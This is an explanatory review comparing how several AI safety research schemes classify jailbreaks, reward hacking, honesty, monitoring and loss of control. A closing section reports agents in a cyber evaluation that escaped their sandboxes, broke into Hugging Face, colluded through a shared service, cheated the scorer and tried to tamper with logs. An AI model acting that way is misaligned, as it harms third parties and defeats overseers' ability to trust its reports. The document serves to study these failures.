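| Development and deployment methods | Pretraining; finetuning; evaluation; interpretability; jailbreaks and prompt injections; poisoned data and backdoors |
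| Sociotechnical challenges | Which values to encode; malicious use; untrustworthy systems; economic disruption; weak governance |

The first group concerns theory. Engineers can vouch for a bridge or a nuclear reactor because they understand the physics, but nobody understands LLMs nearly as well, and Anwar and colleagues doubt that behavioral tests can make up for this. The second group covers techniques that developers already use but that fall short. The third covers questions that need help from fields such as law and the social sciences, though many of them are technical too.

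The list is wider than the definitions. Malicious use is one of the 18 challenges, although the definition of safety leaves out intentional harm.

### Three of the challenges

In-context learning, from the first group, is a model's ability to learn a task from its prompt without changing its parameters. For example, a doctor could show a model three patient notes labeled by urgency and have it label a fourth. This ability is useful, but it also lets a model acquire behavior after release that its developer never tested.

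Anwar and colleagues describe two explanations of how LLMs learn from their prompts. One is that training gives the model a stock of patterns and the prompt selects among them. This accounts for learning from examples, but not for learning from interactive feedback or for tasks that are truly new. The other is that the model has learned a learning algorithm and runs it on whatever the prompt contains. Bai and colleagues proved in 2023 that a transformer (the usual LLM design) with 2L layers can simulate L steps of gradient descent (the standard training algorithm) on a small neural network. The proof doesn't show that real LLMs do so. Even for a task as simple as fitting a straight line to data, researchers disagree about which algorithm a trained transformer runs.

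One open question is whether there is anything a prompt can't make a model do. Petrov and colleagues proved in 2024 that a fairly small transformer can approximate any continuous function given the right prompt. If the same is true of the models companies sell, no amount of safety training could rule out jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. But the proof relies on hand-picked parameters and unrealistically long prompts, and nobody knows whether ordinary training produces models with this property.

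Pretraining is one of the challenges in the second group. An LLM first learns to imitate a huge amount of internet text, so it picks up stereotypes, private information and instructions for crimes. Developers can filter the text, but simple filters miss harm that depends on context. They also remove a disproportionate amount of text by and about marginalized groups, which makes the model worse at the language those groups use. Some disturbing text, such as histories of slavery and genocide, also has to stay in the training data.

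Eight research questions follow. Some concern how to find harmful text, trace a bad answer back to the text that caused it, or rewrite passages instead of deleting them. Another concerns "task-blocking" models, which would strongly resist learning certain harmful tasks. A further question builds on work by Korbak and colleagues, who put a "good" or "bad" marker before each training sentence, based on estimates of what people prefer. The model learned from both kinds of text, and the researchers then asked it only for the good kind. They found it critical to use these markers throughout pretraining. Google researchers training a larger model, PaLM 2, greatly reduced toxic output by marking only a fraction of the documents. In 2024, researchers still had a poor understanding of why the method worked.

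This challenge is titled "Pretraining Produces Misaligned Models," and the failures it covers include making up facts. A model that invents a drug dose may not know the right one, which would be a failure of competence by the survey's definition. "Misaligned" therefore has a broader meaning in the title than in the definition.

The third group includes the question of whose values a model should have, which Anwar and colleagues set aside when they settled on the developer's intent. They divide it into five parts: how to justify a choice of values, what to do when values conflict, whether "lotteries" (accidents of circumstance) bias which values get encoded, how to measure the values a model has, and whether "value alignment" is the right framework at all. Suppose two patients are equally sick and one has small children. Some people would treat the parent first, and others would find that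 wrong. Researchers can test which patient the hospital's system favors, but they can't determine by experiment whether that choice is right.

### Alignment as the umbrella

Ji and colleagues start with four properties that an aligned system would have, which they abbreviate as RICE.

| Property | What it requires of the system |
|---|---|
| Robustness | It works reliably in varied situations and withstands disruptions nobody foresaw |
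| Interpretability | People can understand its decisions and intentions, and it does not conceal its reasoning |
| Controllability | People can direct it and intervene when they need to |
| Ethicality | It follows global moral standards and respects the values of human society |

The four are intermediate objectives, listed "in no particular order." Ethicality is the hardest to define. Ji and colleagues cite surveys in 20 countries by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which identified ten values that people recognize across cultures. They caution that such findings may not hold in other times and places. People who agree on a list of values could also still disagree about which patient goes first, because they may weigh those values differently.

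The survey divides alignment into forward alignment, which is training a system to meet a set of requirements, and backward alignment, which is checking whether the system meets those requirements and revising them.

Forward alignment starts with learning from feedback. People can give a system the right answer, a score, a demonstration, or a comparison between two of its outputs. Chatbot developers often use comparisons. People choose the better of two answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the chatbot to score well with that model. Comparisons are easy to make but lose information. Ji and colleagues repeat an example in which action A is always worth 1, while action B is worth 10 in 40% of cases and nothing in the rest. B is worth 4 on average, but A wins 60% of the comparisons, so a system that learns from them will tend to prefer A.

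The rest of forward alignment concerns keeping a system aligned under distribution shift, when its inputs change. The CoinRun agent failed at this. A system can also cause the shift itself, as when a video site's recommendations change what its users like. Researchers can make the training algorithm less sensitive to such shifts, or broaden the training data to include adversarial inputs or cooperation with other agents.

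Backward alignment consists of assurance and governance. Assurance covers safety tests, interpretability tools, red teaming, and checks on a system's values. Governance covers rules made by governments, companies and outside auditors, along with international agreements and decisions about whether to release models openly. Ji and colleagues include governance because assurance can't account for all the complexities of the real world.

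The "backward" work goes on before, during and after training, not only afterward. For example, tests might show that the hospital's system ranks patients too low when they speak little English. The hospital would then add a requirement that language must not affect urgency, the developer would train the system to meet it, and the tests would begin again.

Ji and colleagues considered building on the split between inner and outer alignment, which Christiano's tree uses. They note complaints that people understand the terms differently and that the split creates unnecessary problems. In their scheme, learning from feedback roughly replaces outer alignment, and learning under distribution shift roughly replaces inner alignment. The scheme also includes assurance and governance, which go beyond both.

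The four properties and the four kinds of work don't match one to one. A table in the survey lists controllability and ethicality as the main objectives of training on human comparisons, and robustness as the main objective of training on hostile inputs. Every kind of governance serves all four properties, so they can't be used to distinguish one governance project from another.

### Why robustness changes places

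In the RICE scheme, robustness is part of alignment, so a chatbot that gives in to a jailbreak is not fully aligned. Anwar and colleagues could call the same chatbot aligned, because it may be trying to do what its developer wants even when it is tricked. They treat its weakness as an obstacle to assuring its safety, and they list jailbreaks and misaligned pretraining as separate challenges among the six in their second group.

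The different definitions of alignment explain only part of this. If Anwar and colleagues adopted the broad definition, a successful jailbreak would count as an alignment failure, but it would stay where it is in their list, because they sort gaps in knowledge by the kind of work that might close them. The list has no entry for alignment, which is one of the two goals, along with safety, that the gaps prevent researchers from achieving.

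Ji and colleagues classify the properties of an aligned system, so everything on their list counts as part of alignment. They treat interpretability, like robustness, as one of these properties, and also as a technique for checking whether a system is aligned. The other survey describes interpretability as a set of tools that don't yet work well enough.

Ji and colleagues treat alignment more broadly in some chapters than in others. Robustness, as they define it, covers any kind of failure in unfamiliar conditions, but their discussion of distribution shift covers only whether a system keeps its alignment, not whether it keeps its capabilities. A triage system that still aims to treat the sickest patients first, but can no longer identify them, would fall outside that chapter. This restriction is close to Christiano's narrow sense of alignment.

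According to *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models*, researchers now also associate "robustness" with resilience, a model's ability to recover after something has gone wrong. Neither survey's placement of robustness depends on this meaning.

### The model as a component

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, April 2026) uses a third arrangement, with five stages of risk management as its main categories. It takes this structure from international risk management standards and applies it to frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems that can do a wide range of tasks.

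| Stage | Subdivisions |
|---|---|
| Risk planning | Establishing the scope and context; setting objectives; setting criteria |
| Risk identification | Identifying risk sources; identifying potential events, controls and consequences |
| Risk analysis | Internal information gathering; external information gathering; severity of consequences and likelihood |
| Risk evaluation | Determining risk acceptance; deployment decisions |
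| Risk mitigation | Data-level, model-level, system-level and ecosystem-level mitigations |

They also name the people best placed to work on each open problem and label the problem by type: a lack of scientific or technical consensus, misalignment with or challenges to established risk management frameworks, or shortcomings in implementation despite consensus and alignment. "Misalignment" here means that AI companies' safety practices don't fit the way other industries manage risk, and doesn't refer to an AI system's goals.

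Alignment in the usual sense, training a model to behave as people want, appears mainly under model-level mitigations, alongside robustness and "machine unlearning," which tries to remove harmful abilities. At the system level, Ziosi and colleagues treat the model as a component of something larger. Monitors watch its inputs and outputs, control mechanisms adjust it while it runs, and guardrails block it when it is about to break a rule. Ecosystem-level measures include sharing documentation and reporting serious incidents. Under this scheme, a hospital might leave the ranking system's goals alone and require a nurse to confirm any ranking that moves a patient with chest pain down the queue.

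The order of the levels is deliberate. Product safety engineers prefer to make the product safe first, then add guards, and rely on warnings last, because a guard can fail and people may ignore a warning. Ziosi and colleagues order their mitigations similarly, starting with the data and working outward. By this logic, an aligned model should be more dependable than a monitor watching a misaligned one. That depends on whether developers can make lasting changes to a model's behavior, and the evidence on this is mixed.

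### Pretraining and finetuning by 2026

Filtering pretraining data looks more promising now than it did in 2024, at least for some purposes. Ziosi and colleagues cite emerging evidence that it can leave models robustly ignorant of complex subjects in science and engineering. It has worked less well against simpler tendencies such as toxicity. One likely reason is that a model needs many specialized facts to help with a chemical attack, and a filter can find most of the documents that contain them. Rudeness is common in the data, and a model can easily learn it from a few examples. If so, filtering is better at removing dangerous abilities than at giving a model good intentions, which are the concern of alignment in the narrow sense.

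The second challenge, finetuning, has changed less. Developers finetune models by training them further on a smaller, selected set of examples, which they use to make models refuse harmful requests. Anwar and colleagues reported that a little more training on bad examples could undo finetuning, and described evidence that its effects are shallow. Lin and colleagues compared models before and after finetuning and found that only a very small share of word choices changed, mostly in safety disclaimers and conversational style.

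By 2026 researchers had developed unlearning methods that suppress harmful abilities in most situations. Determined users can still restore them with clever prompts or further training, according to Ziosi and colleagues. They also cite a public competition, reported in 2025, that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. These attacks show that jailbreaks could still get past the models' safeguards, though calculating a success rate would also require the number of failed attempts.

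A newer concern is harm that builds up slowly. After a 16-year-old died by suicide in April 2025, chat records showed that ChatGPT had given harmful advice and mentioned suicide 1,275 times across many separate conversations over several months. Ziosi and colleagues point out that developers test many behavior controls on short exchanges. A model could pass these tests on nearly every reply and still do serious harm over months of use.

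### Should a survey rank its problems?

None of these works ranks its problems by importance. They therefore offer limited help to a foundation that has money for ten projects and must choose among 200 questions, each about the size of a doctoral dissertation.

For their list, Anwar and colleagues prioritized challenges that were foundational, clear rather than speculative, ready for research, and highly relevant to harm from current and forthcoming models. These criteria tend to exclude dangers that nobody has observed yet, however serious, although the list includes some, such as collusion among AI agents.

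They aimed for breadth because they wrote mainly for junior researchers and newcomers, whom they encourage to pick the sections that suit them. They also thought the one earlier work devoted to LLMs was too narrow, because it covered only accidental mistakes in specifying objectives. Ji and colleagues likewise wanted a comprehensive review that beginners could follow. For a student choosing a thesis topic, a broad list may well be more useful than a ranking, because the right choice depends a great deal on what the student is good at.

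Ziosi and colleagues aim instead to keep companies, regulators and standards bodies from duplicating one another's work. They warn against treating the number of problems at each stage as a measure of importance, because people may understand a stage with few entries too poorly to say what is wrong. They also hope the document will help people set priorities, but a regulator can use it only to find which problems are its responsibility, not which to take up first.

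Ranking is also difficult because the value of solving one problem can depend on the answer to another. If ordinary training does produce models that some prompt can turn to any purpose, research on refusals can achieve only so much, and monitoring becomes more worthwhile. A survey could point out such dependencies without claiming to know which danger is worst. Anwar and colleagues do this in places, for example by linking the limits of in-context learning to whether anyone can prevent jailbreaks. Readers who want judgments of importance have to look to the ratings in the 2021 scheme or to surveys in which experts rank research areas.

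## Where does alignment go when research is sorted by stage of development or type of risk?

Ziosi and colleagues grouped open problems by the steps of risk management. The Singapore Consensus, an international list of research priorities, groups research mainly by the stage of a system's life at which the research would be used. It began at a conference in Singapore on April 26, 2025, with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. They came from universities, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and government bodies including the British, Japanese and Korean AI safety institutes. Several worked at Chinese institutions such as Tsinghua University. A committee of eight wrote a draft based on existing agendas, including Anwar and colleagues' survey, and participants' comments led to several rounds of changes.

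*Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) divides technical safety research into three areas. Risk assessment means finding out how severe and how likely a harm is. Development covers specification, design and verification before release. Control means monitoring a finished system and intervening where needed. Some of this comes from the 2015 priorities, and Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who co-wrote them, sat on the committee. The glossary distinguishes verification from validation using the same two questions as the 2015 priorities.

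The areas overlap because people disagree about what counts as part of a system. For example, a company might put a filter in front of a language model to block questions about biological weapons. The filter is a form of control if the system is only the model, but building it is development if the system includes the filter. Song and colleagues use this example, but the area numbers in their caption don't match the explanation, apparently by mistake.

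### The fourth area

A second meeting, on May 18 and 19, 2026, had participants from 13 countries, and more than 100 people contributed to the new edition. In that edition, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) made societal resilience, which means preparing institutions and infrastructure to withstand AI failures and misuse, a fourth area. The 2025 edition had covered it in one paragraph at the end of the control chapter. They made the change because incidents of misuse and malfunction had grown, which showed that "harm prevention efforts alone are insufficient."

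Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that realistic AI videos appearing to show child sexual abuse increased by more than 26,000% between 2024 and 2025, presumably from a small base. They also say that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. A user can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model and run it without oversight, so its developer can do little to stop misuse after release.

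There is good reason to separate resilience from control. A hospital can monitor its own ranking system and switch it off, but it can't do that with a model that a criminal has downloaded to break into its network. It can still patch its software and keep copies of its records. The new area also took over incident response from control, along with monitoring of the wider AI ecosystem, such as tracing where a harmful model came from. It also includes the infrastructure that AI agents need to deal with one another safely online. It overlaps somewhat with systemic safety in the 2021 scheme, which also looks beyond the model.

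Both editions cover general-purpose AI and leave out AI policy research and narrow systems such as self-driving cars. The hospital's ranking program would therefore count only if it ran on something like a large language model. The boundary between technical research and policy is hard to maintain in the fourth area, where the goals include incident reporting, public education about AI and new market mechanisms for agents. Bengio and colleagues also warn that technical solutions alone will be "far from sufficient."

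### Alignment across the chapters

Neither edition has an area for alignment, but both define it in a glossary as "creating/modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals, and values." They add that current work emphasizes behavior, because scientists don't know what coherent goals or values, if any, today's systems have. The 2025 edition doesn't claim that its definitions are better than anyone else's.

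This is a broad sense of alignment, like Ji and colleagues', and it covers much of the Consensus. It includes robustness, since a robust system keeps behaving as intended. Control is also meant to keep a system behaving as desired. It differs from alignment mainly in timing, since alignment means creating or changing a system and control means watching over it afterward.

Much of what earlier agendas called alignment comes under specification and validation, close to where the 2015 priorities put it. For example, a chatbot that learns to say things its users approve of may pander to their opinions, and Bengio and colleagues link such behavior to mental health crises and suicide. One proposed approach is the assistance game, in which a system is uncertain about its user's goals and has to infer them, but it is unclear how to define those goals when preferences are incomplete or easy to change.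 The chapter also discusses whose wishes should count. It calls disagreement about how AI should behave "a fundamentally unsolvable problem," but suggests that developers borrow procedures people already accept, such as voting.

Design and verification contain more alignment research. Design includes the choice of pretraining data, which affects a model's tendencies as well as its abilities, and work on honesty, which tries to stop models from asserting things they internally represent as false. To verify a system, researchers may look inside the model for signs of deception. They also study whether a chatbot's "persona" is consistent enough to predict how it will behave in new situations.

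Risk assessment includes research on loss of control, meaning scenarios where AI systems operate outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. Assessors have to find out whether a system can undermine control, for example by evading oversight or carrying out cyberattacks. They also study its propensities, or how often and why it uses such capabilities. A propensity to resist oversight would be a failure of alignment in nearly any sense of the word. But people could also cause loss of control by deliberately releasing a highly autonomous agent or gradually handing over their institutions to AI.

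Propensities are hard to measure when a model can tell that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that its tests could not provide reliable evidence of whether the model was aligned.

In the control chapter, alignment comes up again under scalable oversight, which here means having people or less capable systems supervise more capable ones. The overseer may itself be an AI system, and Bengio and colleagues say nobody has verified whether such overseers are aligned, which they call a core research gap. The gap matters more as companies increasingly use AI to oversee their internal AI research. Scalable oversight is an odd fit for this chapter because in the 2016 list and in Christiano's work, it was a way to train a system, which happens before release.

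Some topics changed stage between the two editions. Research on whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer moved from verification in 2025 to control in 2026. Both placements make sense, because people can read the reasoning during a test or while the system is in use. The 2025 control chapter had an entry for corrigible systems, which don't resist shutdown. The 2026 chapter has no such entry, though a companion report on agents includes interruptibility among its ten principles.

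### Google DeepMind's four risks

In April 2025, Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, whose first author, Rohin Shah, had earlier commented on Christiano's and Koch's maps of the field. DeepMind's 2018 scheme sorted research into specification, robustness and assurance. The 2025 paper starts instead from the ways AI could cause severe harm, meaning harm serious enough to damage humanity significantly. A self-driving car crash doesn't count, because fatal car crashes already happen regularly.

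| Risk | What happens | What drives it |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent | The user is an adversary |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent | The AI is an adversary |
| Mistakes | The system causes harm without realizing it | The real world is complex |
| Structural risks | Many people, organizations or systems cause harm together, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it | Incentives and culture |

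Misalignment differs from a mistake in that the system knows it is causing an outcome its developer doesn't want. In the paper's example of a mistake, an AI agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line and causes a power cut because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. The same power cut would be misalignment if the agent had known that it would happen and that its developer didn't want it.

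The paper uses "knowingly" very broadly, to include a system with an "instinctive" bias and one whose training has convinced it that the developer is wrong and that some harmful action is good. Misalignment covers more than deception, because the system doesn't have to hide what it is doing. But it covers less than a failure of alignment in the Singapore glossary, where a system that overloads a power line by mistake has also failed to behave as intended. The paper's scheme is closer to Christiano's tree. Misalignment roughly matches his alignment branch, mistakes match competence, and structural risks match part of coping with AI's impacts.

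Investigators may find this distinction hard to apply after an incident, because they would need to know what the system knew. Song and colleagues note that researchers can sometimes use interpretability tools to determine what a system assesses to be true. In other cases, researchers don't know whether the system assesses anything to be true, which leaves "dishonesty" without a workable definition. "Knowingly" would be hard to define for the same reason. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes interpretability research as still in its early stages.

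The four areas can overlap, and the paper calls them "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive." For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help copy its parameters to another computer. A jailbroken chatbot can fit the definitions of both misuse and misalignment, since a user has asked for something harmful and the system may know that its developer would object. Harm from a system that its developer deliberately made harmful fits none of the four areas, because misuse, misalignment and mistakes all involve harm that the developer didn't intend, and structural risks exclude harm that one person could have prevented.

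Shah and his coauthors sorted by type of risk, but they grouped risks that call for similar defenses, so some overlap does little harm. They separated misuse from misalignment because the measures against a malicious person differ considerably from those against a malicious AI.

### Why only two of the four?

The paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment. It sets mistakes aside because they involve no adversary, so ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, should work as well for AI mistakes as for human ones. It also recommends making systems more capable, keeping them out of situations with extreme stakes, checking their actions automatically and deploying them in stages. It leaves out structural risks because each may need its own solution, often a new norm or institution, which a single developer has little power to create.

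The argument for leaving out mistakes relies on human mistakes having very rarely caused harm on this scale. The paper admits that this is partly because severe harm is such a high bar. The human record may also be a poor guide to AI, since thousands of copies of one model could make the same mistake at once, faster than people could correct it. Staged deployment would help by limiting the number of copies in use before anyone notices a fault. Leaving mistakes out is easier to defend in a paper about catastrophes than it would be in a hospital, where misjudging a single patient matters.

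Under the plan, developers address misuse by first testing whether a model has dangerous capabilities. If it does, they train it to refuse harmful requests, restrict who can use it, monitor its use, and protect its parameters from theft. The plan has two lines of defense against misalignment. The first is to train an aligned model. AI systems help people judge answers they couldn't assess alone, for example through debate, and developers look for unusual situations in which the model still behaves badly. The second is to treat the model as an untrusted insider, to limit the damage if that training fails.

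Several tools appear in both plans:

| Tool | Against misuse | Against misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Detect users who are trying to reach dangerous capabilities | Detect harmful actions by the model |
| Access control | Limit who can use the model | Limit what the model can reach |
| Red teaming | Testers act as malicious users | Testers prompt or finetune the model to attempt harm |
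| Argument from inability | The model lacks the capabilities a malicious user would need | The model could not cause severe harm even if it tried |

Some of the repetition is only in the names. Restricting a model to approved customers, for example, doesn't stop it from deleting files it shouldn't touch. Monitoring is more similar in the two cases, but only the misalignment plan has to cover the possibility that an AI monitor is itself misaligned and deliberately doesn't report what it finds.

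### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts risks by type but puts the defenses in a separate chapter. It is the second edition of a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, which governments commissioned at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. More than 100 experts contributed to this edition, with advice from a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organizations.

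The three types are malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use covers criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions include reliability problems and loss of control. Systemic risks are effects on jobs and human autonomy. Malicious use is close to DeepMind's misuse, but the malfunctions category combines most of what DeepMind separates into mistakes and misalignment, and none of the headings mentions alignment.

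The chapter on risk management covers institutional challenges, management practices, technical safeguards and monitoring, open-weight models, and societal resilience. It therefore discusses monitoring in one section instead of separately for each risk. This avoids repetition, but readers have to work out which safeguard addresses which danger. The arrangement suits a report for policymakers, who may need an overview of the available safeguards before they focus on a particular threat.

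The first edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), used the same three types of risk but also covered environmental damage, privacy and copyright. The second edition considers only "emerging risks," which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. This narrower scope is partly meant to complement other assessments, including the work of a United Nations panel.

The report and the Consensus both give societal resilience its own heading but, like the two 2016 lists, they are not independent. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and sits on the steering committee of the Consensus. The 2025 report inspired the structure of the Consensus, and the 2026 Consensus links its resilience area to the corresponding section of the 2026 report.

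### Choosing between stage and risk

Sorting by stage suits organizations because the people who train, test and run a model are often on different teams, and each team can turn to the chapter on its stage. An organization also knows whether its system has been released, but it may not know what the system knew or who intended harm.

The drawback is that a single alignment problem, such as sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with its users, can end up in several chapters. The 2026 Consensus places its cause under specification, because developers rewarded the chatbot for approval. Risk assessment covers both OpenAI's tests in April 2025, which failed to catch excessive sycophancy in GPT-4o, and a study of Reddit posts, where users were increasingly discussing emotional dependence on chatbots nearly six months before mainstream journalists reported it. Monitoring to identify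 vulnerable users comes under resilience. Each team can find its own task this way, but no chapter explains how far better training would reduce the need for the other measures.

The 2026 edition partly makes up for this with a guide for policymakers that sets out priorities by type of risk and refers to the relevant sections. Its entry on loss of control lists sections on assessment, control and resilience, but none on development. A reader who relied on it would learn how to detect and contain a misaligned system, but would miss the sections on giving a system acceptable aims.

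DeepMind's plan keeps these steps together, which makes it easier to see how one affects another. It warns that training on a monitor's alarms may teach the model to hide bad behavior rather than stop it. The 2026 Consensus puts a similar warning in its control chapter, although the people training the model need it most.

Sorting research by type of risk can hide the fact that work on one risk may worsen another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, because a system that reliably pursues the goals people give it is also useful to people with terrible goals. They believe that alignment methods could in principle avoid this, and they recommend robustness, control methods and especially good governance to limit the danger.

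The objection is weaker against DeepMind's plan, at least for ordinary users. The plan aligns a model with its developer's intent, so a well-aligned model should refuse a malicious user. The conflict remains for anyone who can retrain the model, including a thief who has stolen its parameters. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* lists as a benefit that its techniques could align models to arbitrary targets, because regulators could then require behavior that is hard to define precisely. A thief could use the same techniques to give the model new aims. The paper places protecting the parameters under misuse, but this protection also helps prevent a thief from undoing the model's alignment.

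## Does one research problem land in the same place in every scheme?

The table shows where four research problems fall in six of the schemes: reward hacking, adversarial inputs (inputs designed to make a system fail), honesty in language models, and interpretability. A dagger (†) marks a placement inferred from a scheme's definitions. The other placements come from people who wrote or used the scheme. In the DeepMind row, these come from the 2019 ICLR workshop that borrowed DeepMind's categories.

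| Scheme | Reward hacking | Adversarial inputs | Honesty | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident list, 2016 | Wrong objective | Left out, as security | Wrong objective, if training rewards pleasing falsehoods† | Left out, as transparency |
| DeepMind, 2018 | Specification | Robustness† | Specification† | Assurance |
| Christiano, 2019 | Outer alignment† | Competence or inner alignment† | Alignment† | Inner alignment, as a tool† |
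| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021 | Alignment | Robustness | Monitoring | Monitoring† |
| Ji and colleagues, 2023 | Forward alignment† | Robustness, within alignment | Interpretability, within alignment† | A property of aligned systems and a means of assurance |
| Singapore, 2026 | Specification, and again in control | Design, with testing in verification | Design | Verification |

None of the four research problems falls in the same category in all six schemes, though some of the differences are only in wording. Four schemes put interpretability under assurance, monitoring or verification, and all three words refer to checking a system.

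### Why the placements differ

Reward hacking happens because an objective scores the wrong thing, so schemes that sort by cause put it under wrong objectives or specification. Hendrycks and colleagues sort by defense and put it under alignment, because the hazard is in the model. But the remedies they recommend include robustness and monitoring. A team making scoring models harder to fool would be working on reward hacking, yet its papers might well be labeled "robustness."

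*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* sorts research by stage of development and places reward hacking in two chapters. The chapter on specification describes a model that looked for weaknesses in how its programming work was scored. It wrote "let's hack" and found solutions that passed the tests without solving the problems. The chapter on control covers reward hacking again because models that seek loopholes make safety tests less trustworthy, which is now a leading concern among the people who design those tests.

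In Christiano's tree, where an adversarial input belongs depends on its effect. If a forged test result makes the hospital's system misjudge a patient, the system still has the right aim, so the failure is one of competence. It becomes an alignment failure if a hidden message gets the system to serve the attacker's goals. Ji and colleagues would count both as failures of robustness, and therefore of alignment. The Singapore scheme separates the people who build defenses from those who test them by attacking the finished system, although one laboratory may do both.

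Honesty is under monitoring in the 2021 paper and under alignment on the later website. It can go under either because a lie makes a model harder to check and is also a fault in the model. The 2026 Consensus also distinguishes a dishonest model from an incompetent one, which never formed an accurate belief. Christiano's tree separates alignment from competence in much the same way.

The Consensus classifies a closely related problem under "control." Language models have explained an answer with a logical argument when they actually got it from a hint, such as the correct answer always being "B."

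Interpretability has no natural place in a list of causes of failure, because it isn't a failure. The Singapore Consensus puts it under verification but reports that some developers have begun using it to monitor running models, which would fall under control.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, it was running the agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and ran the agents in sandboxes meant to isolate them from the internet. The agents got out through a shared software service. An internal research model that OpenAI had not intended to release was responsible for much of the activity.

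Agents in separate sandboxes also used the shared service as a message board. About 1,200 took part in the wider cheating effort and 700 in the attack, according to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*.

OpenAI describes the motive as reward hacking, since the agents looked for solutions online instead of finding the flaws themselves. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's tests, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198.

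Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research published an independent investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Greenblatt (2026) reports in a summary with the same title that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked on the whole test. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept cheated answers, and tried to tamper with logs. This is still reward hacking, but with more deception than a search for answers would involve. OpenAI also found attempts to trick the automated scorer, but little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers.

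The whole event is an accident in the 2016 sense because no person intended the harm, although it looks like an attack. The table divides it into four parts, and all the placements are inferences.

| Scheme | Alignment: agents cheated | Monitoring: staff let tests continue after warnings | Containment: agents left the sandbox | Systemic safety: Hugging Face had exploitable flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
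| Accident list, 2016 | Wrong objective | No entry | No entry | No entry |
| DeepMind, 2018 | Specification | Assurance | Assurance | Outside the scheme |
| Christiano, 2019 | Alignment | Coping with impacts, loosely | Coping with impacts, loosely | Coping with impacts |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021 | Alignment | Monitoring | Systemic safety | Systemic safety |
| Ji and colleagues, 2023 | Forward alignment | Backward alignment | Backward alignment | Outside the scheme |
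| Singapore, 2026 | Specification | Control, and organizational safety under risk assessment | Design, as sandboxing | Societal resilience |

The cheating fits somewhere in every scheme, and OpenAI's account of the training supports attributing it to a wrong objective. During training, one agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got access to the original, copied it and was rewarded for the copy. OpenAI also found that agents probed their surroundings in unintended ways more often as one of the training runs went on. The message board may have come from something closer to goal misgeneralization. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes they generalized this habit to unapproved channels.

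Whether the agents were misaligned in Christiano's narrow sense is harder to establish. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks." But these tasks required hacking, so an agent might have misunderstood which targets were allowed. The attempts to fool the scorer are better evidence of a wrong aim, since an agent that thought its method was allowed would have had little reason to hide it. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* says that the published scoring software for ExploitGym penalizes answers reached by an unintended route. Agents that found this software could have learned from it that cheating was against the rules.

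Some evidence points instead to what OpenAI had told the agents. In preliminary experiments, their tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI used the instructions and surrounding software from its commercial products. Those instructions encourage a model to stay within bounds. Clearer instructions could have prevented much of the harm, which would make this partly a specification problem even in a model with bad habits from training. But OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together, so the experiments don't show how much of the improvement came from each.

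The monitoring failure was partly human. A security tool raised an alert on June 27, and staff traced the activity to ExploitGym but advised that the run could continue. On July 5, they found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the shared service. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed some weaknesses and resumed cyber tests on July 7. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs."

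OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Better detection might have helped, but the June alert shows that staff also had to recognize what they were seeing and stop the test. The Singapore scheme covers that response under organizational safety, which includes how quickly a company escalates concerns and whether it plays them down. The monitoring area in the 2021 scheme is about detecting hazards and is much less concerned with such decisions.

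None of the six schemes has a separate heading for containment. The 2026 Consensus discusses sandboxing under design, as a way to limit what an agent can do, but a sandbox operates while the agent is running, so it could equally count as control. In the 2021 scheme, the nearest area is systemic safety, which includes securing the ordinary software around a model. That area also covers the flaws in Hugging Face, which would fall under societal resilience in the Singapore scheme.

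Some of the evidence for these placements is more independent than the rest. The METR and Redwood investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. They concentrated on July 7 to 13 and did not cover earlier incidents in training. They could check what the agents did and how they reasoned, but the case for a wrong objective in training depends on OpenAI's own account. Commenters on LessWrong objected that the investigators couldn't query the main model and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 models to read the transcripts, although one of these models had taken part in the attack.

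### Comparing amounts of alignment research

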